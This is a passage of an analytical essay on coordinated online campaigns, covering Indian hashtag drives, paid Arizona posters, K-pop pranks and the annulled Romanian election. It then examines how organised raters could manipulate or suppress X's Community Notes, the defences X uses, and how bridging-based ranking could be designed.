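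Organised buying by BTS fans very probably kept Olivia Rodrigo's "good 4 u" from returning to No. 1 in the summer of 2021. Nobody has published an estimate of how many listeners Rodrigo lost as a result, or of how many people discovered BTS because of the chart and kept listening.

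## Do payment and central direction make real supporters inauthentic?

Fans who organise bulk buying usually do it openly and with their own money, but political campaigns are often less open. A party can pay people to post, write their posts for them or hide its own involvement, and critics have treated each of these as a sign that the support isn't real. Campaigns in India, the United States and Romania combined these practices differently, so comparing the campaigns gives some idea of which practice matters most.

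### Volunteers with a script in India

In *Trend Alert* (2021), Jakesch, Garimella and colleagues studied how supporters of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), India's governing party, made hashtags trend around the 2019 election. They joined 664 public WhatsApp groups and found 75 campaigns by searching for messages that named a hashtag and linked to a Google document. They then collected about 2.4 million tweets and looked for matches to the ready-written text in the documents.

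One campaign promoted #ModiMeinHaiDum, a slogan about the strength of the prime minister, Narendra Modi. An organiser asked a group of 250 people to start posting at 9 a.m. on 19 March and gave them a list of 100 tweets to choose from. By 9.05, 68 people had posted almost 500 tweets from the list, or about seven each. By 9.30 the hashtag had 4,800 tweets and was trending across India. It stayed on the country's trending list for eight hours.

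On average, only 141 people per campaign copied the prepared tweets, yet 69 of the 75 hashtags trended nationally. Schlessinger and colleagues reported that 62 trended on the day of the campaign. Most hashtags began trending after about 5,000 tweets in half an hour. Some of those tweets were retweets or came from people who had simply joined the conversation, and other volunteers may have written their own posts, so 141 probably understates the number who took part. News outlets picked up 32 of the hashtags.

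Jakesch and colleagues found no sign that anyone paid the volunteers. Most people joined only one or two campaigns, and paid workers would presumably have joined more. But the 3 per cent who joined more than five campaigns posted 21 per cent of the prepared tweets. Of the 50 people who joined more than ten, 40 were politicians, members of the BJP's social media wing or people who declared a link to the party or an allied Hindu nationalist organisation. Some of them may well have worked for the party.

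The party's role was only partly hidden. Anyone could join the WhatsApp groups, and for 42 of the campaigns Modi's official app offered the same tweets. But a Twitter user who saw the hashtag would have known none of this, and some organisers asked volunteers to "alter it a bit" instead of copying the text exactly.

Jakesch and colleagues conclude that the occasional participants were genuine supporters, but that the campaigns were not a grassroots movement. By August 2020 they had seen no significant action by the platforms against people who took part. Earlier that year, Twitter had suspended accounts of people Michael Bloomberg's presidential campaign had hired to post its messages. Payment does not fully explain the different treatment, because Twitter had also shut down an app that American conservative activists used to post ready-written tweets, citing its spam policy.

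### Paid teenagers in Arizona

In September 2020 the Washington Post reported that teenagers in Arizona were posting pro-Trump messages for money. The Daily Herald's *Pro-Trump group pays teens to post online*, a reprint of the investigation, describes how the teenagers took their wording from a shared online document and posted it mainly in replies to news organisations and prominent Democrats. The marketing firm Rally Forge ran the campaign for Turning Point Action, a conservative group. Relatives of one teenager said he earned an hourly rate, plus bonuses if his posts drew more engagement.

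An analysis for the newspaper found 4,401 identical tweets from about two dozen accounts, or roughly 180 each. The posters didn't disclose that they were working for anyone. People familiar with the work said the posters used each line a limited number of times to avoid automatic detection and had instructions to change its beginning and end.

Turning Point Action called this "sincere political activism conducted by real people". The head of Rally Forge compared the shared documents to those of a campaign phone bank, and said the firm let the young people decide how much to reveal because they risked online bullying and physical harm. At least some of them probably believed what they posted. One 16-year-old said the work was fun and that he did it with his friends.

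Twitter suspended at least 20 accounts, citing a rule against coordinating with or compensating others to amplify content artificially, "even if the people involved use only one account". Facebook deactivated some accounts and continued to investigate.

Shannon McGregor objected in WIRED that other supporters, including teenagers skilled at social media, had also worked together to push a hashtag or a cause, and that the platforms seemed to respond differently each time. McGregor blamed this inconsistency on a blurred line between coordinated behaviour and ordinary campaigning.

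This is a strong objection to any rule against central direction, because most political organisations tell their supporters what to say. It is less convincing as a defence of everything Turning Point Action's contractors did. The comparison with a phone bank is also imperfect, because callers normally tell voters which campaign they represent, while the teenagers presented themselves only as Trump supporters or young Republicans.

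Facebook's investigation later found that many of the accounts were fake and used stock photographs. In October, Gleicher (2020) announced in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior* that the company had removed 202 Facebook accounts, 54 Pages and 76 Instagram accounts and banned Rally Forge. Some of the accounts had posed as left-leaning people in 2018. After Facebook's automated systems caught most of the fakes, the operators switched to "thinly veiled personas", with slight variations on the operators' own names. Twitter removed 262 accounts, according to DFRLab's *In the United States, the threat of election disinfo is mostly home-grown* (2020).

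The fake accounts made Facebook's decision easier, but they did not answer McGregor's question. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Analysis of an October 2020 Facebook Takedown* says that most of the network's content was fairly standard advocacy and that the comments drew little response. It also found that many of the commenters were not real people. If Rally Forge had used only real teenagers with one account each, Facebook would have had no false identities to act on.

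Another case in Gleicher's announcement shows the difference between direction and false identity. People linked to the youth wing of Azerbaijan's ruling party wrote comments during what looked like regular weekday shifts. They mostly used authentic accounts to create Pages that looked like other people's profiles. Facebook removed 589 accounts and 7,665 of these Pages, or about 13 Pages per account. Through these Pages, one commenter could add a dozen apparent supporters to the public debate, whereas an Indian volunteer who posted a party's tweet added only one.

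### K-pop fans with no paymaster

K-pop fans took part in American politics in 2020 without pay or party backing. During the protests after a police officer murdered George Floyd, they filled the hashtag #WhiteLivesMatter with clips of their favourite singers. They encouraged one another publicly, and anyone who opened the hashtag could see the joke.

A trending list that counts posts containing a phrase gives a dance video under #WhiteLivesMatter the same weight as a post by someone who believes in the slogan. The fans who posted these videos pushed a hashtag they despised up the list, though they also made it useless to people who wanted to read it.

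K-pop fans also joined the Tulsa ticket prank that June. Trump's campaign boasted of more than a million requests, but the city's fire department counted about 6,200 people in the 19,000-seat arena. The false bookings probably kept nobody out, because the campaign had not limited tickets. But they misled the organisers, and the plan depended on secrecy, as the teenagers' work in Arizona did.

No one paid these fans, and no central organisation directed them. They were still less sincere than most of the Indian volunteers, in that a reservation normally means someone hopes to attend, and these fans did not. A platform that looked only for payment or central direction would miss the deception.

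### The Romanian election

Călin Georgescu, a little-known ultranationalist, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024. Two days before the runoff, the Constitutional Court annulled the result. It cited non-transparent use of digital technology and artificial intelligence, along with violations by "state actors", according to the Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia’s Digital Trace in Romania’s Political Crisis*. Other Romanian authorities named Russia.

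One part of the campaign used real people who mostly did not know whom they were helping. A declassified *Information Note* from Romania's Ministry of Internal Affairs describes about 130 TikTok accounts whose owners posted scripted videos about the qualities of a good president. They received about 400 lei (€80) per 20,000 followers, and most did not mark the videos as paid publicity. The script named no candidate, but many comments under the videos named Georgescu, and the ministry suspected that some came from fake accounts. When the influencers learned who had benefited, most disowned their videos, leaving 51 online.

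The ministry thought the campaign closely resembled a Russian one in Ukraine, which had also paid small influencers to follow instructions. Within weeks, the investigative outlet Snoop.ro reported that the National Liberal Party (PNL), a centre-right party with its own candidate, had paid for the influencers, which would explain at least part of the money (Kroet, 2024, *Romanian centre-right party's TikTok campaign used for far-right win*). Paying influencers to follow a script is ordinary marketing, so the resemblance to a Russian operation was weak evidence about who was in charge.

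How PNL's money came to help Georgescu is still unclear. PNL's agency, Kensington Communication, says it chose the hashtag "balance and sincerity" and that someone else changed it to "balance and verticality" on the platform that recruited the influencers (Spotmedia, *The company that carried out PNL's TikTok campaigns denies promoting Călin Georgescu*). The agency filed a criminal complaint. In November 2026 it again denied taking money to promote Georgescu and called the ministry's note hasty (Codruț, 2026, *Kensington Communication spune că nu a luat bani*). *Doi ani de la alegerile anulate* (Neag, 2026) reported on 4 December that prosecutors were still working on the case.

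The PNL campaign probably contributed little to Georgescu's rise. Its videos had 2.4 million views, while his main hashtags had 1.4 billion, according to DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate preceded by Telegram and TikTok engagement* (2024). The figures aren't quite comparable, because the hashtags also reached people outside Romania, but the second is more than 500 times the first.

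Other money came from Bogdan Peșchir, an IT expert. Snoop.ro reported that he gave more than €1 million to TikTok users who promoted Georgescu. Georgescu's main supporter has been formally accused of buying votes, according to VSquare. In their request for Peșchir's arrest, described by Buciu (2026) in *Stenograme*, prosecutors allege that he spent millions of euros promoting Georgescu, who had declared no campaign spending. These are accusations, and the sums may overlap. If they are accurate, they show that private money supported what looked like an unfunded campaign, but not necessarily that the people who received it were insincere.

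DFRLab found that supporters used Telegram to organise activity on other platforms, and noted that this was not inherently illegal. TikTok later reported that a network of 27,217 accounts had used a seller of fake engagement to post comments in favour of Georgescu and the nationalist party AUR, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). The article dates this activity to December, after the first round, but that may be the month in which TikTok acted. The ministry's note says that it had found no artificial amplification on TikTok up to polling day.

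Romanian authorities still blame Russia. In September 2025, the general prosecutor said that Russia had run a large hybrid campaign to influence the vote (Romania Insider, *Romania’s cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says*, 2025). A few months earlier, VSquare had written that nobody had yet been able to prove Russian involvement. AUR, which is hardly neutral, published its own report of more than 400 pages attacking the annulment in November 2026 (summarised in Rachieru, *Ce cuprinde raportul AUR despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024*, 2026).

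The European Commission opened a case against TikTok in December 2024 over whether it had done enough to protect the election. The case has no deadline (Fortune, 2024). On 8 October 2026, a spokesperson said the Commission was still requesting a large amount of evidence and could fine TikTok up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover (DailyBusiness.ro, *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România*, 2026). Separately, the Commission has preliminarily found that TikTok's feed draws users into harmful "rabbit holes".

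### Which marker fits best?

A marker is useful if it matches the judgement people would reach after thinking a case through and would still accept if their opponents ran the campaign. The table compares the cases.

| Case | Paid? | Supplied script? | Organiser hidden from the audience? | Did participants mean it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian hashtags | No sign of it | Yes | Mostly, though the official app showed the party's role | Probably |
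| Arizona teenagers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some did |
| K-pop fans and #WhiteLivesMatter | No | No | No | No, but the joke was obvious |
| Tulsa tickets | No | Shared instructions | The plan was hidden from the rally's organisers | No |
| Romanian influencers | Yes | Yes | Yes, and from most of the influencers too | Most did not know whom they were promoting |

A script is the least reliable of the three markers. Charities write letters for their supporters to sign, and marchers chant slogans that other people wrote. The Quaker campaign for a ceasefire in Gaza probably worked in a similar way. Supporters may agree with every word of a sentence they borrow, and it is often better than what they would have written themselves.

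Payment is a better test, but it still labels too many people inauthentic. A trade union's press officer earns a salary for posting about a strike, and few readers would object if her profile stated her job. They would object more if she posed as a commuter with no connection to the union who supported the strikers. The payment test also misses the Tulsa prank, which cost its organisers nothing.

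Hiding the organiser explains more of these reactions than the pay or the script does. If every post from the Arizona teenagers had carried the words "Paid for by Turning Point Action", readers could have recognised the posts as advertising. Critics could still have complained about false claims on postal voting, or about employing minors to make them. Once the posts were labelled, also removing the pay or the script would have made much less difference. The Romanian influencers are the most serious case, because even they did not know what they were supporting.

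An organiser may, however, have a good reason to hide. A dissident who writes slogans for a protest could go to prison if the government learned her name, and most people would not think less of the protest because she stayed anonymous. India's governing party had no such excuse. The best test therefore seems to be whether someone has hidden a fact that would change how a reasonable audience understood the support, without needing to hide it for safety.

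This test also covers the Tulsa tickets, where people hid that they did not intend to come. But it makes the organiser's identity only one of several relevant facts, and a moderator has to decide which facts the audience would care about. Twitter's rule against paid amplification is cruder but easier to apply.

### Disclosure as a remedy

If concealment is the main problem, the obvious remedy is to require people to say who paid them and who organised the campaign, while still allowing them to post. *The inauthentic network industry on TikTok* (2025), on the Romanian campaign, from the election observer network EPDE, also distinguishes between requiring disclosure and banning posts. Under Romanian rules, someone whose activity makes them a political actor may continue to post but must label the material. Not everyone who writes about a candidate becomes a political actor, and EPDE accepts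 that it is hard to tell how much of the online activity was legal.

The Romanian influencers show why the duty can't rest only on the person posting. They could have disclosed the payment, but most could not have named Georgescu because they didn't know he was involved. The recruitment platform was better placed to record who ordered the videos and any changes to the instructions. Even that record might not have been enough, because the ministry thought the company that placed the order might be fake and said it could not be found afterwards.

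TikTok's rules may have discouraged influencers from disclosing that they were paid. The company says it does not accept paid political advertising, so an influencer who labelled a video as a paid political message would have been admitting to breaking the rules. EPDE found that Meta and Google gave fairly good access to information about paid political advertisements, while TikTok did not. The ministry says that TikTok failed to follow instructions from Romania's electoral bureau to mark election material. The Guardian's *TikTok breached EU advertising transparency laws, commission says* (2025) reports that in May 2025 the European Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok was not open enough about who paid for advertising on it.

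Requiring unpaid volunteers to label every post would be excessive when they are repeating slogans they like. It would be more reasonable to ask the organiser to publish the hashtag, the start time and the prepared text, and to let the platform put a note beside the trend. The BJP already published much of this information in Modi's app.

Adding a note to the trend would probably work better than discounting the copied posts. Jakesch and colleagues found 82,200 tweets with prepared text, or about 1,100 per campaign, but hashtags that trended averaged 42,400 tweets by the end. Even allowing for gaps in the data, removing the copies would cut only a small part of the total. With a note, readers would know how the trend began, however many of the later posts came from people who joined in after seeing it on the list.

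### What a ranking system could learn from disclosure

A paid post and an unpaid one can be identical, yet they say different things about public opinion. Suppose 20 per cent of users like a politician. Without payment, 10 per cent of the people who like her post in her favour, as do 0.5 per cent of everyone else, perhaps to please a friend. The chance that someone who posts likes her is

(0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.005) = 83%

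Now suppose a campaign offers all users money to post. Of those who like her, 80 per cent accept, along with 60 per cent of everyone else. The chance falls to

(0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.60) = 25%

That is barely more than the 20 per cent the system would have estimated without any posts. The payment has not made the politician's admirers less sincere, but their posts are no longer much use as evidence. If the campaign pays only people who already support her, as Turning Point Action said of the teenagers it paid, every post may be sincere. But the number of posts then depends on the campaign's budget, so it is still a poor guide to how many supporters she has.

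The posts alone don't show which calculation applies. The system also needs information about payment, and disclosure is the simplest way to get it. Unpaid organising matters too, because a trending list treats a sudden jump at 9 a.m. as news. If the organiser has announced the start time, the system can treat the jump as one decision that many people carried out, while still counting each of them as a supporter.

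Using disclosure in a ranking creates an incentive to lie, however. If a campaign loses a share *d* of its reach when it discloses, and has a probability *p* of being caught when it doesn't, honesty pays only if

penalty > (d / p) × value of the campaign's full reach

With a 40 per cent loss of reach and a 10 per cent chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed four times the value of the whole campaign. A platform could lower that figure by showing the label without reducing the post's reach, which makes *d* smaller, but the ranking would then not use the information the label revealed. It could also try to raise *p* by checking payment records, but that is slow. In Romania, police, tax officials and prosecutors all had powers that no platform has, and two years later the case over who redirected PNL's campaign is still open.

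## Does agreement across groups withstand organised raters?

Bridging doesn't depend on campaigns disclosing who organised or paid for them. But it stops resisting one-sided crowds if organised raters can pass for people who usually disagree with each other.

Community Notes is the best system on which to test this, because X publishes both the code and the ratings.

### Synthetic consensus

The model infers viewpoints only from past ratings, so a group could in principle make its accounts appear to hold opposing views and then have them agree on a note. Selvam and colleagues, who work at Stanford and on X's Community Notes team, call the result synthetic consensus.

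They simulated this with X's real ratings up to January 2025, without changing anything on the live site. For notes less than two weeks old, they estimated how many extra ratings a coordinated group would need to raise a note's score to the 0.40 required for publication. The table shows the share of notes that would need fewer than ten.

| Note's starting score | If the group could adopt only the viewpoints that simulated accounts had reached | If it could adopt any viewpoint found among real raters |
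|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 (low enough to count as "not helpful") | 0% | 0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (everything under the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure is the 10.7 per cent for notes in the lower half. The 7.0 per cent beside it relies on a safer assumption, since the simulated accounts did reach those viewpoints. By either figure, a few raters could rescue a mediocre note but not one that raters had clearly rejected.

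A low score doesn't mean that a note is wrong. Many notes fall short of the threshold because few people have rated them, so some of the notes that a group could push over it deserve to appear.

Selvam and colleagues tested only the core model, so 10.7 per cent is not an estimate of what a group could achieve on X today. The simulation also left out other people's reactions. A note attracts more ratings once it appears, and those ratings may get it removed. But their method may have overestimated the number of ratings a determined group would need.

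### How X defends the system

X adds several checks to the core model. One looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes in similar ways. X can discard their ratings, or recalculate the scores without them to see which notes change a lot. This works best against a group that acts repeatedly. Like all such detectors, it can also flag people who rate alike because they have similar tastes.

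Another check requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the main divide, and sometimes more. This stops a one-sided crowd, but it adds little protection against a group whose accounts already appear to be split between the two sides. X also recalculates each score without the most active 0.1 per cent of raters. If the score then falls too low, the note has to wait for more ratings.

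X added a further defence as a result of the Stanford collaboration. Contributors can rate any note they come across, but X also asks some of them to rate particular notes. It now calculates a second score from these requested ratings alone, and does not show a note if its two scores differ too much.

### Why solicited ratings help

An organiser can tell supporters which note to rate but can't control whom X asks for ratings. Suppose 100,000 people rate notes, and 400 of them are fans of a singer who have agreed to praise a flattering note about her. If all 400 rate it, they can easily outnumber the other volunteers. But if X asks 500 of the 100,000 at random, only about two will be fans. If 40 per cent of the others like the note, about 40 per cent of the solicited ratings will be favourable, however enthusiastic the volunteers are.

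X doesn't have to know why the two results differ. The volunteers may be conspirators with false viewpoints, or honest fans who come equally from the left and the right, a case the bridging model gets wrong on its own. Either way, they don't represent raters in general, and X can act on that without accusing anyone.

Random selection also gives a movement influence roughly in proportion to its size. If 30 per cent of all raters supported the singer, about 30 per cent of the people X asked would too. Her fans could still campaign, but they would gain much less by all going to the same note.

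Sampling raters makes manipulation more expensive. Selvam and colleagues estimate that, without sampling, pushing one vulnerable note over the threshold costs about $30, nearly all of it for maintaining ten accounts. If X asked only 1 per cent of raters about each note, the group would need 100 times as many accounts, at a cost of about $3,000.

The method gives a group whose members always answer more influence than its numbers justify, because other people can ignore a request. Small samples are also unreliable. With 20 solicited ratings, of which about 40 per cent are favourable, the standard error is 11 percentage points, so X has to tolerate fairly large differences or wait for more answers. The check as Selvam and colleagues describe it can only stop a note from appearing, so it can't bring back a good note that a group has voted down.

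### Voting notes down

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported that during the 2024 UK election five accounts voted against 97 per cent of the corrective notes on 84 tweets by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other Conservative accounts. The five also regularly wrote notes arguing that the tweets needed no correction, sometimes in identical words. Two of them were active almost exclusively during the election.

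This is good evidence that the accounts were working together, but weaker evidence that they got notes removed. Indicator says the effort "appears" to have removed more notes than usual, and that nobody knows who was behind it. Some of the group's arguments were correct, and some of the notes it opposed stayed up.

Notes also disappear often without any known campaign. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, followed 43,782 notes that had appeared publicly between late 2022 and mid-2024, and found that 30.2 per cent later vanished. They estimated that the odds of this were about 18 per cent higher if the post was about politics and 22 per cent higher if its author was verified. Notes on a prime minister's election tweets were therefore at above-average risk anyway, although notes on right-leaning authors' posts were somewhat less likely to disappear.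 Isolating the effect of the five accounts would require comparing these notes with notes on similar tweets that the group had left alone.

Chuai and colleagues also found that ratings rose by 39 per cent as soon as a note appeared, and by 90 per cent for notes that later vanished. People who usually agreed with the note's author became more favourable, and those who usually disagreed became less so. Personal bias, partisan disagreement and coordination could each produce this pattern, and the data can't distinguish between them.

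Five accounts could plausibly have tipped some notes. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that the score in X's core model works out as

score = average adjusted rating × k / (k + 8.97)

where k is the number of ratings. Each adjusted rating is what remains after subtracting the overall average, the rater's usual generosity and the effect of viewpoint. The 8.97 acts like about nine extra ratings of zero, which hold the score down until enough real ones arrive.

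Suppose a note has a score of 0.42, and five raters of average generosity then mark it "not helpful". If viewpoint has no effect, each adds an adjusted rating of about −0.17. With 50 earlier ratings, the note falls to 0.37 and loses its place. With 200, it falls only to 0.41 and keeps its place.

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, studied suppression on a larger scale. They ran X's published code on invented ratings, so they could decide in advance which notes were truly helpful. Each dataset had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, spread among notes and raters much as on X. Some raters deliberately marked down helpful notes that leaned towards one side.

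When these hostile raters made up about 20 per cent of the total, almost none of the helpful notes they targeted appeared. Notes leaning the other way were unaffected. If the other raters were polarised, or rated mainly one side's notes, as few as 5 per cent hostile raters could suppress nine-tenths of the targeted notes.

X has a filter that removes anyone whose ratings match the final verdict less than two-thirds of the time. It worked well in the simulations while hostile raters were scarce. Once there were enough of them to change the verdicts, their ratings matched often enough to pass the filter.

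Five per cent of all raters would be a very large conspiracy on the real site. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) reports that about 605,000 people write or rate notes in a month, so 5 per cent would be about 30,000. Indicator compared its five accounts with the simulation, but the simulated raters were scattered across all the notes, whereas the five accounts concentrated on 84 tweets. On a note with 50 ratings, five accounts would be 10 per cent of the raters. The simulation makes Indicator's report more plausible but does not confirm it.

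X could detect suppression on the scale of the simulation, provided it could tell which side each note favoured. In the simulation, the share of targeted notes that appeared fell from about 20 per cent to 1 per cent, while the share for other notes rose slightly. X could also use solicited ratings to keep a note up when the people it asked still found it helpful.

### How much depends on a few people?

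Very active raters can have a large effect without organising. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, analysed about 184 million ratings from 1.3 million people. A fifth of the raters gave about four-fifths of the ratings, and the most active tenth were the most politically one-sided.

Nudo and colleagues then reran X's algorithm without the most active raters. When they removed ten raters, 4,587 of the 152,565 published notes (3 per cent) lost their "helpful" status. When they removed 10,000, about 0.8 per cent of all raters, the set of notes rated "not helpful" had only a 69 per cent overlap with the original.

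Part of this effect probably comes from losing ratings, whoever gave them, because a note needs a minimum number to pass. Removing the same number of ratings at random would show how large that part is. The ten most active raters may also be doing useful work. Still, a system meant to find broad agreement looks fragile if thousands of its decisions depend on ten people. X's check that leaves out the top 0.1 per cent, or about 1,300 people on these figures, seems a reasonable precaution.

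*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) proposes giving more influence to raters with a better record. Its model multiplies a note's quality by a number for each rater, ρ. This number is high if the person's ratings, after allowing for viewpoint, tend to follow the quality estimates derived from everyone's ratings. X's model in effect sets ρ to 1 for everybody.

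They tested this on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election. On busy notes, the new model needed 26 to 40 per cent fewer ratings to match the old one's accuracy. When they added coordinated attacks to the real data, the targeted notes' scores moved substantially less than under the old model. However, the method treats agreement with the emerging consensus as a sign of good judgement. An organised group with enough patience might earn a good record on notes it didn't care about, and a rater who is often right before others would lose influence.

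### What does bridging cost minorities?

Most of these defences make it harder for a note to appear, and few notes do. In the January 2025 data, 7.9 per cent of notes had appeared. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues give 9.4 per cent for notes written from 2024 to mid-2026, and say that the share has broadly declined since May 2024. These figures don't by themselves show that the system is unfair, because some notes are poor and others are unnecessary. But raters had rejected only 4 per cent of the notes in the 2025 data, so most of the unpublished ones were still waiting for a decision.

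Waiting is a particular problem for small communities. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) found in *Two Fault Lines* that notes typically get 37 ratings overall and 19 in Greek. By Laprevotte's formula, a note with 37 ratings needs an average adjusted rating of 0.50 to reach the threshold, and a note with 19 needs 0.59. X published 7.8 per cent of the Greek notes in their data, compared with 10.9 per cent of all notes. After they adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek figure rose to 11.7 per cent, so the shortage of raters explains most of the gap.

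Small communities don't always do badly, though. Korean notes had even fewer ratings, typically 15, yet X published 14.2 per cent of them. Of the ten language communities that Andreou and Sirivianos compared, only Hindi remained below the overall rate after the adjustment.

Some of this loss is avoidable. Laprevotte looked at about 530,000 waiting notes that had met every requirement of the core model except the score. A third would pass if they received more ratings like those they already had. Laprevotte's alternative rule publishes a note when the evidence for it is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence for several notes that X has already published. In a test on 857,256 recent notes, it published 35,945 that X had not. Raters whom X had asked at random judged these about as helpful as the notes that only X had published. But X's requirement for more ratings also makes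 coordinated support harder, so relaxing it could help manipulators as well as small communities.

More raters would not help a cause whose supporters are all on one side, because bridging gives extra support from one side little weight. Many causes start with support from the people they affect and gain other supporters later. A ranking that requires agreement across groups can hide such a cause from the people who have yet to be persuaded.

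The same can happen to corrections. ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, reports in *The trust consensus paradox* that accurate, well-sourced notes about politically charged events frequently went unpublished. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X had published 27 per cent of notes about scams but only 7 per cent of those about immigration and 6 per cent about Israel and Gaza.

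They also found a second division among raters, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided raters politically, X published 71.5 per cent of those that divided raters least on this second dimension and 11.7 per cent of those that divided them most. A note can therefore win agreement from left and right and still go unpublished because raters disagree about whether to trust an institution such as a health agency.

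These notes scored just as low when Andreou and Sirivianos added the second division to the model, so adding it wouldn't get the notes published. It would show where the notes' support came from. X would then have to decide whether to require agreement across both divisions, which would be stricter than the present system, or accept agreement across either, which would be more lenient.

Researchers disagree about whether to add a second viewpoint score. Goyal and colleagues warn that most people rate less than 1 per cent of notes, so the score might mostly capture noise. Selvam and colleagues worry that the model would start bridging differences in taste, such as humour or writing style. Andreou and Sirivianos answer the first objection well, at least for the full dataset. Adding a second score to the model reduced its error by 6 per cent when predicting ratings not used to train it, while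 adding a third reduced the error by only 0.3 per cent. They also estimated raters' positions from their ratings on other topics, and these positions helped to predict ratings of notes about Covid-19 and Ukraine.

Bridging may also change what people write. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) compares Community Notes before and after the introduction of bridging in March 2022. Contributors and notes became less divided along ideological lines, while the estimated quality of notes stayed the same. The mix of contributors may have changed too, so the comparison can't show that bridging was the cause. If it was, people may have learned to write fairer notes, or they may have stopped writing notes that only their own group would support.

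### Using bridging as one part of a ranking

Defenders of bridging can reply that a feed doesn't have to treat it as a condition for appearing. Community Notes places a correction under someone else's post, which is a good reason to demand wide agreement. A feed could instead add bridging to its other measures:

final score = (1 − w) × engagement + w × bridging

Suppose a minority's campaign post scores 0.9 for engagement and 0.3 for bridging, while a pleasant post about the weather scores 0.6 and 0.8. The campaign post ranks higher as long as w, the weight on bridging, is below 0.375. However, if a one-sided bloc raises its post's engagement from 0.5 to 0.9, the final score rises by 0.32 when w is 0.2, but by only 0.20 when w is 0.5. A platform therefore can't reduce the disadvantage to minorities without giving organised blocs more influence.

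X took a tentative step towards bridging in its feed in June 2025, when it began a pilot in which selected contributors rated ordinary posts to help build an algorithm that finds posts people with different perspectives like. X used Community Notes data to pick some participants with a range of viewpoints and chose the rest at random, according to Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025). Social Media Today quotes X as saying that the ratings would not affect a post's reach, though they might later help to "spotlight" posts, so the pilot did not test how bridging affects a feed.

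*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) provides the best field evidence. Over six months around the 2024 US election, a browser extension showed 9,386 people either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X. Across all five alternatives, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The effect is small, but the extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

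One of the five, Diverse Approval, was close to the mixed ranking that defenders of bridging have in mind. It left most of the feed alone and replaced posts about political and social issues with others that both Republicans and Democrats would probably value. It was estimated to reduce polarisation, but the effect was not statistically significant on its own. The two alternatives with significant effects were one that added news from reliable sources and one that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones.

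Stray and colleagues did not test whether such a feed could withstand organised raters. The Diverse Approval version used an AI model instead of votes to predict whether a post would appeal to both parties. A group therefore could not have inflated the result with coordinated ratings, but it might have learned to write posts that the model would wrongly classify as appealing to both.

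## Can an optimisation target capture the difference?

A music service that distrusts play counts could build an optimisation target from saves, shares, skips and anything else in its records. There is a simple argument that no such target would be enough to tell enthusiasm from manipulation.

Imagine that a thousand devoted fans promote a new song. Another thousand people reluctantly promote a different new song by doing exactly what the devoted fans do. They don't care for the music, but they have friends in the singer's fan club.

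1. An optimisation target is a calculation from the logs, which are the service's records of what users did.
2. The devoted fans and the reluctant participants leave identical logs.
3. The same calculation on identical logs gives the same result.
4. Therefore the target gives both songs the same score.

The argument is valid, and it also applies to a more sophisticated model, because that model would still have only the logs to work from. If 70 per cent of past songs with logs like these turned out to have devoted fans, the model could sensibly give both songs a 70 per cent chance of having them. That would be right on average, but too low for the song with devoted fans and too high for the other one.

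However, real groups seldom leave identical logs. The service also decides what to record, and can go and collect more evidence.

### Later use, surveys and disclosure

Reluctant participants will probably do what their friends asked and then stop. Suppose that in the month after the campaign, when nobody is reminding them, 60 per cent of the devoted fans and 20 per cent of the reluctant participants play their song again. One person's return is only modest evidence of devotion. If the service starts by assuming a listener is equally likely to be devoted or reluctant, a return raises the chance of devotion to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75 per cent. The evidence for whole groups is very strong. With 1,000 people in each group, about 600 devoted fans and about 200 reluctant participants return, and if people decide independently, chance would rarely move either number by more than about 30.

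Researchers have tried a related idea. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) mentions a recommender that uses the timing of people's return visits to a platform to judge whether its recommendations match their considered preferences. To apply this to a song, a music service would have to exclude plays it prompted itself, since a successful campaign may put the song into everybody's recommendations. Searches and plays from a listener's own library would be better evidence. The main drawback is delay, because a weekly chart can't wait a month to see whether listeners return to a song.

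A quicker method is to survey users about what they want to see. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. They rated the algorithm's choices 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, but its political choices 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. These differences are small, but they arose without an organised campaign, so engagement was already an imperfect guide to what people said they wanted.

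Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranked each person's 20 or so tweets by that person's survey answers. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. A full-scale version might behave differently, since this one had so few tweets to choose from and half of them had already been selected for engagement. Still, the result suggests that a survey answer can express loyalty as well as satisfaction. A devoted fan asked about a rival singer's new single, for example, may be thinking mostly about the rival.

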